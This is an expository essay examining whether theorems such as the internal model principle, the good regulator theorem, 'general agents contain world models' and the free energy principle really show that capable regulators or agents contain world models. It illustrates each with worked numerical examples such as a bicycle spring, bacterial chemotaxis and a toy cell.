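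The autonomy criterion adds almost nothing to the error feedback assumption. A commenter on Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language explanation, asked whether the theorem simply assumes its conclusion. Harwood replied that this sounded about right, and that the extra claim is that the assumptions naturally hold when real controllers work. Wonham partly answers the objection with a second theorem, which derives error feedback from robustness. If perfect regulation survives a rich enough range of changes to the exosystem and the plant, the controller's next state can depend only on its own current state.

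This notion of a model is stronger than the one in the good regulator theorem, because it excludes a controller that stays constant while the exosystem varies. The internal model theorem also concerns the controller's internal states, not only its inputs and outputs.

### A bicycle and a rock

Thobani argues that the criteria are still too easy to meet, giving the example of a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, and its state is its height H and the coming change in height ΔH. The plant is the frame, which is in a good state when the ground is level. The controller is the spring, and its state is its length and the change in its length.

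Thobani then stipulates that ΔH halves at every step until it is below 0.1, and then becomes zero. If the ground starts at 10 cm and is about to rise by 0.8 cm, its height goes through 10.8, 11.2, 11.4 and 11.5 cm before levelling off at 11.55 cm. Each height produces a different force on the spring, and each force produces a different spring length, so the spring's state is a one-to-one function of the ground's state. Because the ground follows a definite rule, the spring does too, so both criteria hold.

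Yet the spring doesn't seem to model the ground. The ground pushes on it, but nothing uses the spring's length to learn about the terrain, and no one could remove the spring and run it on its own to predict the terrain ahead.

Thobani says the bicycle meets the four assumptions as well as the criteria. Whether it does depends on what counts as a state of the exosystem, or environment. Under the formal conditions in Jose Faustino's *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II*, regulation requires every environment state to correspond to a good state of the whole system. Ground that is at 10.8 cm and still rising is an environment state, and the bicycle is not level in that state. So on the bumpy stretch the spring meets the criteria but not the assumptions.

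If the exosystem includes only the level ground at the end, regulation is perfect and the other assumptions hold, given Thobani's stipulations. But the spring then models only ground of constant height, by keeping a constant length. Even this is doubtful for a real bicycle. Its spring carries the same weight on level ground at any height, so the spring's length doesn't depend on the height. A spring squeezed between the ground and a fixed beam would fit the description better. In either case, the spring plays no part in making the ground level off.

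One might rule out such cases by requiring that the exosystem have no effect on the controller during perfect regulation. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. Later waves don't move it. The rock's radioactivity serves as a clock, which Harwood simplifies, in *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), to whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. High waves coincide with "beach, even" and "seabed, odd", and low waves with the other two combinations. If each pair of combinations counts as one state, the rock alternates between two states in step with the waves. Harwood adds the simpler case of two accurate clocks in different towns, which match each other even though moving the hands of one doesn't affect the other.

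These cases meet the criteria, but they fail Wonham's definition of internal stability, which is stricter than Thobani's summary of it. The definition requires the whole system to end up in the matching states wherever it starts. Two clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart, and a rock that starts in the wrong place for the waves stays there. The spring under the beam does meet the definition, because the ground pushes it to the right length wherever it starts. The examples are therefore stronger objections to the definition of a model than to the theorem.

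### Predictions that something can use

Thobani's stricter standard is that an agent, either the controller or a person, can use a genuine model's predictions. The rock doesn't use its match with the waves. Thobani argues that a person couldn't use it either, because the rock's clock never repeats a state and the list of states for each wave height would be infinite. In Harwood's version each list has two entries, so a person with a radiation counter could predict the waves from the rock. The rock would then be a model for that person but not for itself.

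The integrator does better by this standard. Its stored value feeds into the action and cancels the disturbance. If the sensor broke and reported only zero, w would stay at −2 and the cancellation would continue as long as d stayed at 2. In effect, the integrator predicts that the disturbance will not change. But it contains no prediction of how x would change under each available action, so it is not a world model and could not support the kind of foresight Seligman and his co-authors had in mind.

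The memory that the theorem identifies, w, is also a poor place to look for a goal. Suppose the designer wants x to settle at 5 instead of 0, and replaces x with x − 5 in the controller's equations. Then x goes to 5, but w still settles at −2. If the room also leaked heat, w would depend on both the target and the disturbance, so nobody could read the target from w alone. The target is in the part of the controller that computes the error. If 5 is stored there as an adjustable setting that drives the controller's actions, it is a reasonable candidate for a represented goal, but the theorem takes that part of the controller as given.

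### What the principle found in bacteria

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs and tumbles between them to change direction. Chemicals that attract it lower the activity of the receptors that control how often it tumbles. If the concentration of such a chemical rises and stays high, receptor activity drops and then returns to its earlier level. Biologists call this perfect adaptation. Xiao and Doyle point out that it is the same property as rejecting a constant disturbance in control theory.

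Naama Barkai, Stanislas Leibler and others had found that this return stays precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change greatly. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues showed that Barkai and Leibler's model of the process has integral control built into its structure, and argued that robust perfect adaptation needs some form of integral control.

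In the bacterium, the memory is the number of methyl groups, small chemical tags that raise a receptor's activity. In a simplified version of the model, one enzyme adds tags at a constant rate r, and another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate of b times the activity a. The number of tags therefore changes at the rate r − ba and is steady only when a = r/b, whatever the concentration of attractant. The number at which the tags settle does depend on the concentration, and so records it. Changing the amount of an enzyme shifts the resting level of activity, but activity still returns to that level after a disturbance.

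Here the principle correctly indicated real structure, and the inference depended on robustness. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* notes that cells can also keep a quantity steady through finely tuned reaction rates. This resembles the controller with the fixed offset. Exactness also matters, and *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell.

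None of this establishes what, if anything, the bacterium is trying to do. The regulated quantity is receptor activity, and returning it to its resting level does not in itself provide food. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* interprets the same mechanism as a way to measure whether the concentration is rising or falling, which is useful for finding food. On that view, perfect adaptation is a consequence of the measurement. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, add that a swimming bacterium keeps changing its own input, which can hold its receptors away from the resting level while it navigates. The resting level is therefore probably not the bacterium's goal, even though the theorem treats it as the target.

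### From matching states to beliefs

Cognitive scientists often use "model" in a Bayesian sense, to mean a set of beliefs that new observations revise. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connect this to the control theorists' notion. On their definition, one system models another if its states are a simplified version of the other's and still match them after both systems change. Suppose a counter repeatedly runs from 0 to 5, and a lamp alternates between white on even numbers and red on odd ones. The lamp models the counter because when the lamp is white, the counter is at 0, 2 or 4, and one step later the lamp is red and the counter is at 1, 3 or 5.

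One can treat the lamp's colour as a belief about the counter, expressed as a list of possibilities without probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues proved that any such model of a system without inputs supports a consistent interpretation as Bayesian filtering, the updating of beliefs about a hidden state that changes over time. This filtering is simplistic, though, because the lamp has no input, so observations don't affect its next colour. Its possible beliefs also never overlap, whereas a person might first think that the counter is at 0 or 2 and then that it is at 2 or 4.

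The definition also allows trivial models. If a watch and a river count together as one system, the watch is a model of that system even though it carries no information about the river. Baltieri and colleagues accept this as harmless, but it affects what they can prove about controllers. Their basic set-up assumes that regulation succeeds and that the controller is autonomous. From this they conclude only that the controller models the full system of environment, plant and controller. A lamp that blinks in a room whose temperature stays steady anyway would also count as a model in this sense.

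To show that the controller models the environment, they must also assume that, in the long run, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the full system. This is essentially internal stability again, and they find it strong and hard to motivate. They also assume full observation, so the controller has access to the plant's entire state, not just a few sensor readings.

### Which assumptions a trained network could meet

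Harwood wanted to know whether the principle could work as a selection theorem, a result that lets us infer a system's internal structure from the behaviour it was selected for. He hoped to find a world model, a search process and some representation of values. He accepts the proof, but concludes that its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like an agent. They don't require the controller to affect anything. They also concern only the good states, whereas an agent that steers the world out of bad states presumably needs to model those too.

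Detectability is the easiest assumption to satisfy for a neural network. As Harwood explains, one can always merge environment states that never make a difference to the controller. But the environment in the theorem then has only as much detail as the controller responds to.

The error feedback condition, which requires a controller to be autonomous in the good states, is much harder to meet. A network that drives a car keeps receiving and using new images while it drives well, so it does not meet the condition. Baltieri and colleagues similarly point out that a controller keeping a quantity within a margin must keep reacting to random disturbances. And if the environment is random, no deterministic system without input can keep matching its behavior.

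Internal stability is doubtful for a network with memory, because two different histories can lead to the same state of the environment but leave the network in different internal states.

Treating very good regulation as perfect is not a harmless idealisation, because a system can keep its error small without an internal model. In the room example, u = −400x holds the error at 0.005 with no memory. Wonham notes that error feedback alone can make the final error small if the system reacts very strongly. A small error is therefore weak evidence of an internal model unless one also knows how strongly the system reacts to errors.

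The best candidate for finding an internal model in a trained system is a recurrent network that receives only the error and is trained on many constant disturbances. A recurrent network has an internal state that carries over from step to step. A network without memory always gives the same output when the error is zero, so it can exactly cancel only one constant disturbance. If a recurrent network cancels all of them exactly, it must be in a different state for each and keep producing the right output while the error stays at zero. Researchers could look for those states.

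It is much less clear how to apply the principle to a chatbot, since someone would first have to specify the disturbance, the error and the good states. Wonham wrote that the principle represents "only a primitive 'intelligence'", and he left adaptation and learning as open questions.

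## World model: when limited memory and many tasks require one

A regulator that acts immediately can respond to its input without storing anything, but one that has to act later, on a problem it has not yet seen, must keep some of what it observed. John Wentworth used this fact to repair the good regulator theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the regulator receives an observation X of the system's state S, stores something about X in a memory M, and then loses access to X. A second input, Y, selects a decision problem, which Wentworth calls a game, and the regulator chooses its action using only M and Y.

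The theorem concludes that M matches the posterior P(S | X), which gives the probability of each state after the first observation. Apart from the two rounds of data, it has three conditions:

- In every game, the regulator chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
- M carries as little information as possible while still allowing those choices.
- The games are varied enough. Whenever two observations give different posteriors, at least one game has different best actions for them.

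Suppose someone reads a barometer in the evening and decides the next morning whether to carry an umbrella. Four readings are equally common. Rain follows "low" 70% of the time, "steady" and "rising" 40% of the time, and "high" 10% of the time. Getting wet counts as a loss of 1. Carrying the umbrella counts as a loss of either 0.25 or 0.5, and the person learns which only in the morning. The umbrella is worth carrying if the probability of rain is higher than the loss from carrying it.

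If the cost were always 0.5, the person would only need to note whether the reading was low, and the note would contain 0.81 bits. When both costs are possible, the note has to distinguish three cases. The umbrella is worth carrying at either cost after "low", only at the lower cost after "steady" or "rising", and at neither cost after "high". This note contains 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the reading. The note's three values correspond to the three possible probabilities of rain.

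The general proof works the same way. Two observations with the same posterior, such as "steady" and "rising", have the same best action in every game. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best action is unique.) A memory that distinguished them would contain information that never affected a decision, so a minimal memory does not distinguish them. If two observations have different posteriors, some game has different best actions for them. Y is the same in both cases, so the regulator can choose correctly only if M differs. M therefore has the same value for two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same.

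Unlike Harwood's version of the theorem, this one concerns something the regulator stores, but what is stored can still bear little resemblance to a model. The person with the umbrella could write A, B or C in the notebook and look up the action in a six-entry table, without calculating a probability. The posterior is also only a belief about the state, so it is a world model only if S includes facts about how the environment works, such as which key opens which door.

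### Optimality and minimal memory in training

A regulator can be close to optimal and still have a memory that doesn't match the posterior. If the two umbrella costs are equally common, the lowest possible average cost is 0.281. A person who notes only whether the reading was low has an average cost of 0.300, about 7% more, and needs 0.81 bits instead of 1.5. The note doesn't distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 40% chance. Training that stopped at this point would produce such a regulator, and Wentworth gives no version of the theorem for regulators that only nearly meet its conditions.

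Minimal memory is a stranger requirement, because ordinary training objectives score a system's behavior, not how much it stores. A network with spare memory can keep the raw reading. Anyone can still compute the posterior from that reading, but they could do the same with any copy of the data. A network of fixed size has limited memory, so it must discard something if its input is far larger than what it can keep. This makes Wentworth's conclusion more plausible for such networks but doesn't prove it, since a network can have limited memory without using the minimum. Many language models don't face this limit within a conversation, because they can look back at a whole document when a question about it arrives.

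The variety of games is easier to find in practice, at least for systems trained on many tasks, and it is the condition that the next theorem develops furthest.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the limit on memory and require the agent to be competent at a wide range of goals. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of every one of these probabilities, with a known limit on the error. This is the term's usual meaning in reinforcement learning research, and it is much stricter than anything in the good regulator theorem.

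The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of these subgoals is also a goal, and its depth is the number of subgoals in it. A goal can also include alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report that the machine is broken.

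The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible policy. If the best policy repairs the machine or alerts the engineer 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time. Theorem 1 assumes that the agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

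|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the bound is about 0.053. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it reaches that rate for all goals of depth 2,001, the bound is 0.05.

The bound is loose for rare events. If P is 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and n = 201 the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times P. A very capable agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible without contradicting the theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that agents that have a limited horizon or sometimes fail need to learn only the more common transitions.

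### How choices reveal a probability

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its first action. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and the agent can close the door and try again. The agent achieves its goal if it presses a blue button, then pulls the lever ten times and the door opens at most k times. It also achieves the goal if it presses a red button first and the door opens more than k times in ten pulls. The first press commits the agent to one option, and chance then determines how often the door opens, so the best policy is to press the button for the more probable option.

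When k is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 0.383, so the best policy presses red. When k is 3, the chance of at most three is 0.650, so it presses blue. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because pressing blue when k is 2 would give it only 62% of the best possible chance of success, and it needs at least 90%. With δ = 0.5 the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. More attempts narrow this range. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, and the depth of 201 in the earlier calculation corresponds to 100 attempts.

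An experimenter who repeats these queries for every state, action and outcome can recover the whole model without looking inside the agent. The agent doesn't need to be good at every goal of the given depth, because the proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that goals with just two sequences are enough. For instance, an optimal agent could choose between opening the door once and failing to open it several times in a row. If P = 0.3, three failures in a row (0.343) are more likely than one opening, but four in a row (0.240) are less likely. These two choices place P between 0.276 and 0.318. The error also shrinks faster with depth than in Theorem 1, roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

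### When one step is enough

Theorem 2 in the same paper by Richens and colleagues concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Each goal requires the environment to enter one of a set of states at the next step, and the agent chooses the best action for every goal. Even so, one cannot derive bounds on any single transition probability from the agent's policy.

The proof uses a hypothetical environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probability of a given transition, so the agent's choices don't rule out any value from 0 to 1. At most, we can infer from them that one action is no worse than another at producing an outcome.

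This is a clear counterexample to the premise that whatever performs well contains a model, at least if a model means a set of transition probabilities. The agent performs a large family of tasks perfectly, yet its behaviour doesn't determine a model. Theorem 1 depends on the agent having to compare long sequences of events, in which probabilities multiply.

### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their queries in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for some of the combinations.

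| Maximum goal depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee about it. The recovered models were still fairly accurate for agents with enough experience. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. This is encouraging for applying the method to real systems, which usually do well on average but fail badly at a few tasks. Depths beyond 100 hardly reduced the error further, probably because most of what remained was in what the agents had learned.

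However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The experiment shows that the queries can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, without access to its estimates, when the agent already has one. It does not test whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

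Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never randomises. Cifuentes extended it to agents that do, provided that δ is below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the blue and red buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so at δ = 0.5 it would meet the standard while ignoring the lever. The guarantee is weaker for agents that randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, the new bound is about 0.079 instead of 0.053.

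The same paper extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. Oddly, the theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. After pressing the blue or red button, the agent can wander at random, because the goals set no time limit and it will eventually reach the lever and pull it often enough. The only informed choice it has to make is which button to press at the start, and it may achieve its goal without ever being able to tell that it has.

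Cifuentes acknowledges that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states, although the agent sees only observations. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same observation in every state could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. For a robot with a camera, the result therefore depends a good deal on whether someone judges the robot by what happens or by what its camera shows.

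Another weakness is that Theorem 1 assumes one failure rate for all goals up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses each action from the goal and the current state alone, no bound below 1 on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. For example, if an agent achieves each of 100 independent subgoals 99% as often as the best policy does, it achieves the whole sequence only about 37% as often. The result does not contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the depth in advance, but it limits how far greater depth can make up for failures.

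Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on the lever, its choices determine the lever's probability to within

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + P(1 − P) δ / (1 − 2δ),

whatever it does elsewhere. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100 this is about 0.037, of which 0.031 comes from the failure rate and remains however large n is. Outside the transitions that pass the test, they show that a model reconstructed from behaviour must differ from the true one. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it is suited to environments that the tester already understands.

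This version fits trained systems better, since they tend to be good at some things and poor at others, but its conclusion is also more modest. If an agent handles the lever well, its policy reflects how the lever works, but the agent may be quite wrong about the rest of the building.

### How much one goal reveals

All these results require an agent that can switch between goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask what a policy reveals about its environment if it is optimal for only one goal. The goal is to maximise a reward, added up or averaged over time, which can be any function of the state that is not the same in every state. The environment is of the same kind as before, but n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions.

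They assume at the start that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely, and prove that learning the optimal policy then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. This figure is the information a whole policy carries about how the environment works, whereas Touchette and Lloyd counted the information an action carries about the current state.

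For example, suppose a lamp is either lit or dark, and in each state the agent can press a left or a right button. The reward is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. With two choices in each of two states, there are four possible policies. The best policy is to press, in each state, the button more likely to result in a lit lamp.

If the best policy in an environment presses left in the dark, swapping the effects of the two buttons in the dark gives an environment whose best policy presses right there and is otherwise the same. The swap is reversible and doesn't stretch or shrink the space of possible environments, so the two policies are best in equally large parts of that space. The same argument works for any pair of policies. Policies tie only when probabilities coincide exactly, so ties take up none of the space. The four policies therefore divide the space into four equal parts,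 and learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities to a quarter, which is 2 bits of information. In general there are mⁿ policies, so learning which is best gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

Each of the two bits in this example records which button is better in one of the two states. Learning that the left button is better in the dark raises its expected probability of lighting the lamp from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the right button's from 1/2 to 1/3. This comparison does not rule out any particular value for either button, so the example does not conflict with Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues.

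A table of the policy for 10 states and 4 actions, with one action listed for each state, also takes exactly 20 bits to write down. The theorem shows that none of the table is redundant, in that every entry is informative about the environment. It does not show that the agent has anything besides the table. This environment has 360 independent transition probabilities, so 20 bits describe it very roughly. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside the agent.

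The starting assumption of complete ignorance gives zero probability to any environment in which some transition is strictly impossible, and so to any board game with fixed rules. It also rules out cases like Thobani's golf putt, where the ball goes in whatever the player does. The result still holds for some other starting assumptions, as long as they treat the actions symmetrically. But if people already know that pressing the brake usually slows a car, a policy of braking before a bend reveals less than the formula suggests. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals, and whether the result extends to policies with memory or random choices.

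### From recoverable to used

An experimenter can recover a model from an agent's choices even if the agent never consults one. Suppose an agent handles the lever with a table of ten instructions: press red if k is 0, 1 or 2, and press blue if k is 3 or more. The table is a perfect policy for these goals. By querying the agent, the experimenter finds the switch at 3 and estimates a probability of 0.3. But when the agent looks up an entry, nothing in the agent predicts what the door will do. The experimenter does the binomial arithmetic that turns the switching point into a probability.

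Richens and colleagues accept the distinction. They write that their theorem proves the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The paper's title has also changed. The conference record lists the paper as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, and "need" suggests more strongly than "contain" that the agent uses the model to get its results.

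They say that a world model must be encoded in a capable agent's activations, the temporary values inside a network as it runs, because the activations determine the policy. This is true only of the activations taken together across many different goals. When k = 3, the activations only have to determine whether the agent presses blue or red. The probability can be found only by comparing the agent's answers for several values of k.

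The best argument for a real internal model is that a lookup table would be too big. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical system could store a separate answer for each one. An agent that could handle them all would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate, so I expect it would contain something like a world model.

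But this argument relies on a storage limit that Wentworth assumes and that is not part of Theorem 1. The proof uses few enough goals that a table for them would be small.

The same dispute arose over an earlier theorem. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt considered an agent that adapts to changes in its environment rather than to new goals. The environment is a network of causes and effects, and the agent's decision affects its utility directly, not through other variables. The agent is told about a change, such as a shift in the weather, and returns a policy. If its policies are optimal under a wide enough range of changes, an experimenter can almost always recover the network of causes that leads to the utility. The experimenter again looks for a switching point, this time by mixing two changes in varying proportions and noting where the agent's decision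 flips. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the experimenter recovers part of the network, with errors that grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall from optimal.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* praises the result but calls the term "world model" misleading. The post takes a world model to be a part of a mind that its other processes consult, whereas the theorem is purely about behaviour. Its best evidence is that the recovered model depends on the experimenter's choice of variables. Questioning the same person about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, could yield two different causal networks, neither of which would be *the* model in that person's head. The post also objects that real agents have to detect changes with their senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told about them. One of the paper's authors replied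 in the comments that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must have learned at least as much. This answers the objection about the senses but doesn't show that the agent has a separate part that its other processes consult.

A variant of Theorem 1 makes the stronger assumption that the agent has a model, possibly a wrong one, and acts nearly optimally according to it. The same queries then recover the agent's own model. This could help find out what a planning system believes, but it cannot show that a system has beliefs, because it assumes them.

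*Clarifying the agent like structure problem* discusses whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states must contain a world model and a search process. A commenter there offers a black hole as an example of a system that does this without containing either. The black hole isn't a counterexample to Theorem 1, since nobody can give it a different goal, but it does show how much the theorem depends on the variety of goals.

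To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers need to look inside it. If it does, and they change the internal state that seems to stand for the lever's probability, every decision that depends on the lever should change accordingly. If the agent uses the table of ten instructions instead, altering one entry would change only one decision. Researchers have run tests of this general kind on trained networks.

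### Where the goal comes from

To apply Theorem 1, the experimenter must already know the goal, because the theorem provides no way to discover it. Richens and colleagues explain their result by comparing three procedures. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their own method derives a model from a policy and a goal.

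The theorem's assumptions can rule out an agent with firm preferences of its own. To meet the standard for all goals up to some depth, an agent has to pursue "at most three openings" as readily as "more than three openings", whichever the user asks for. An agent that refused to enter a certain room, whatever its instructions, would have a failure rate of 1 for every goal that required going there. The theorem describes a system that follows instructions, and doesn't show what the system would do without them.

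Wentworth's regulator also gets its payoffs from outside. It fills its memory before the game arrives, so it stores information about the state.

Harwood and colleagues assume a single reward and a policy that maximises it. Their equal-volume argument implies that someone who saw only the policy, and initially considered all environments equally likely, would learn nothing about which reward it maximises. For the lamp, "left when dark, right when lit" is the best policy for keeping the lamp on in a quarter of all environments, and the best policy for keeping it off in another quarter. The same holds for every policy and every reward that varies between states.

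## Free energy: what the principle says and when its conditions hold

The free energy principle is about anything that lasts, whereas the theorems so far are about regulators and agents that do something well. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) states that whatever keeps its structure over time must encode a statistical model of its environment. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, presented the principle partly as a physical basis for ideas such as the good regulator theorem. He described the work, somewhat tongue in cheek, as a theory of every "thing", and his examples include planets, cities and neurons.

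### Surprisal plus an error

In the formula for variational free energy, the model *p* gives probabilities for an observation *o* and for a hidden quantity η that influences it, and the belief *q* is a probability distribution over η:

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | o)].

The term −ln p(o) is the surprisal of the observation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over *q* of ln[q(η) / p(η | o)], which measures how far the belief is from the true posterior. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

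Suppose η is the temperature of a room, in degrees above its usual level. The model gives η a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor adds an error with the same distribution. The sensor reads 2. Under this model readings have mean 0 and variance 2, so the surprisal is ½ ln(4π) + 2²/4, or 2.27 nats. The posterior is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance ½, because the sensor and the prior expectation are equally reliable. A belief with the same variance but centred on *m* has a free energy of 2.27 + (*m* − 1)². This is 3.27 if the belief is centred on 0 and 2.27 if it is centred on 1, which is the minimum for any belief. Only a different reading or a different model could give a lower value. A reading of 0, for example, has a surprisal of 1.27.

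Free energy is surprisal plus an error, but it can be easier to calculate than surprisal itself. Calculating surprisal means adding up the probability of the observation over every possible hidden state, which is rarely feasible when there are many hidden variables. Free energy can also be written as the belief's average inaccuracy about the observation plus the belief's divergence from the prior, and neither part requires that sum. In the example, the belief centred on 1 has an inaccuracy of 1.67 and a divergence of 0.60. The belief centred on 0 has a smaller divergence, 0.10, but a larger inaccuracy, 3.17.

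### Physical free energy and training losses

In physics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. It has units of energy and limits how much work a system can do. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out that the free energy in Friston's principle got its name by analogy and is not a physical free energy. In the example, widening the prior variance from 1 to 3 lowers the surprisal of the reading to 2.11 nats without any change to the room or the sensor.

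Engineers train some machine-learning networks by maximising the evidence lower bound, which is the negative of variational free energy. They choose a model and a family of beliefs, and gradient descent then adjusts the parameters. Friston's principle is supposed to show that the ordinary physics of a persisting thing already amounts to something like this calculation, without any such choice or training. A network trained to lower free energy is therefore no evidence for the principle, and objections to the principle do not apply to such networks. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) make this last point in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* about all work that assumes a free-energy-minimising agent from the start.

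### From a steady state to a belief

The derivation begins with a random dynamical system. Its state *x* changes at the rate

x' = f(x) + ω,

where *f*, the flow, is the predictable part of the motion and ω is rapid random noise.

The state has four parts. External states η belong to the surroundings and internal states μ to the thing itself. Sensory states *s* and active states *a* lie between them and together form the blanket *b*. External states influence the sensory states but not the active or internal ones, and internal states influence the active states but not the sensory or external ones. This pattern of missing influences is called sparse coupling. In Friston's example of a bacterium, the surface is treated as sensory and the filaments just beneath it as active.

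A toy cell shows how the rest works. For simplicity, it has a single membrane variable *b* that does the work of both *s* and *a*:

- η' = b − 2η + noise
- b' = η − 1.5b + μ + noise
- μ' = b − 2μ + noise

The three noises are independent, and each would by itself add a variance of 2 per unit of time.

The derivation next assumes a steady state, in which the probability distribution *p*(*x*) no longer changes even though the state itself keeps moving. In the toy cell, the variances settle at 1 for η, 2 for *b* and 1 for μ. This distribution also serves as the model in the free energy formula. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) say in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that the generative model is simply the steady-state density over external and blanket states. It describes how often each combination of these states occurs, and nothing in the cell has to store it.

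At the steady state, the blanket must be a Markov blanket. This means that once *b* is known, the internal and external states are independent:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

The toy cell meets this condition. Its inside and outside have a correlation of 0.5 overall, but they are uncorrelated among occasions when *b* has the same value, such as 2.

The flow can now be split into two parts. If ℑ(*x*) = −ln *p*(*x*) is the surprisal of a state and ∇ℑ is its slope in every direction, then in the simplest case

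f(x) = −Γ∇ℑ(x) + Q∇ℑ(x).

The two parts of the flow act like forces on a ball in a shaken bowl, where lower positions correspond to more probable states. The dissipative part, −Γ∇ℑ, rolls the ball downhill, counteracting the shaking, whose strength is Γ. The solenoidal part, Q∇ℑ, carries the ball around the bowl at a constant height. A system with solenoidal flow is out of equilibrium, because a film of it would look different in reverse. Defenders and critics agree that living things are out of equilibrium. The toy cell has no solenoidal flow. The slope of its surprisal with respect to μ is 2μ − *b*, and the flow of μ is the negative of that slope.

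The last ingredient is the synchronisation map, which takes the most likely internal state for each blanket state to the most likely external state for that same blanket state. In the toy cell both are *b*/2, so the map leaves the number unchanged. If the inside settled at 10 whenever the outside settled at 1, the map would divide by 10. The map lets an observer read the internal state as the centre of a belief about the outside.

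The coefficients in the toy cell make η and *b* behave exactly like the temperature and the reading in the earlier example. When *b* is 2, the external state has mean 1 and variance ½, and the most likely internal state μ is also 1. If we treat μ as the mean of a belief with variance ½, then at μ = 1 that belief is the correct posterior, and its free energy is 2.27. For other values of μ, the free energy is 2.27 + (μ − 1)², and the flow of μ is the negative slope of this, −2(μ − 1). Apart from the noise, the inside of the cell therefore moves to reduce free energy, and in this sense it looks as if the inside infers what is outside.

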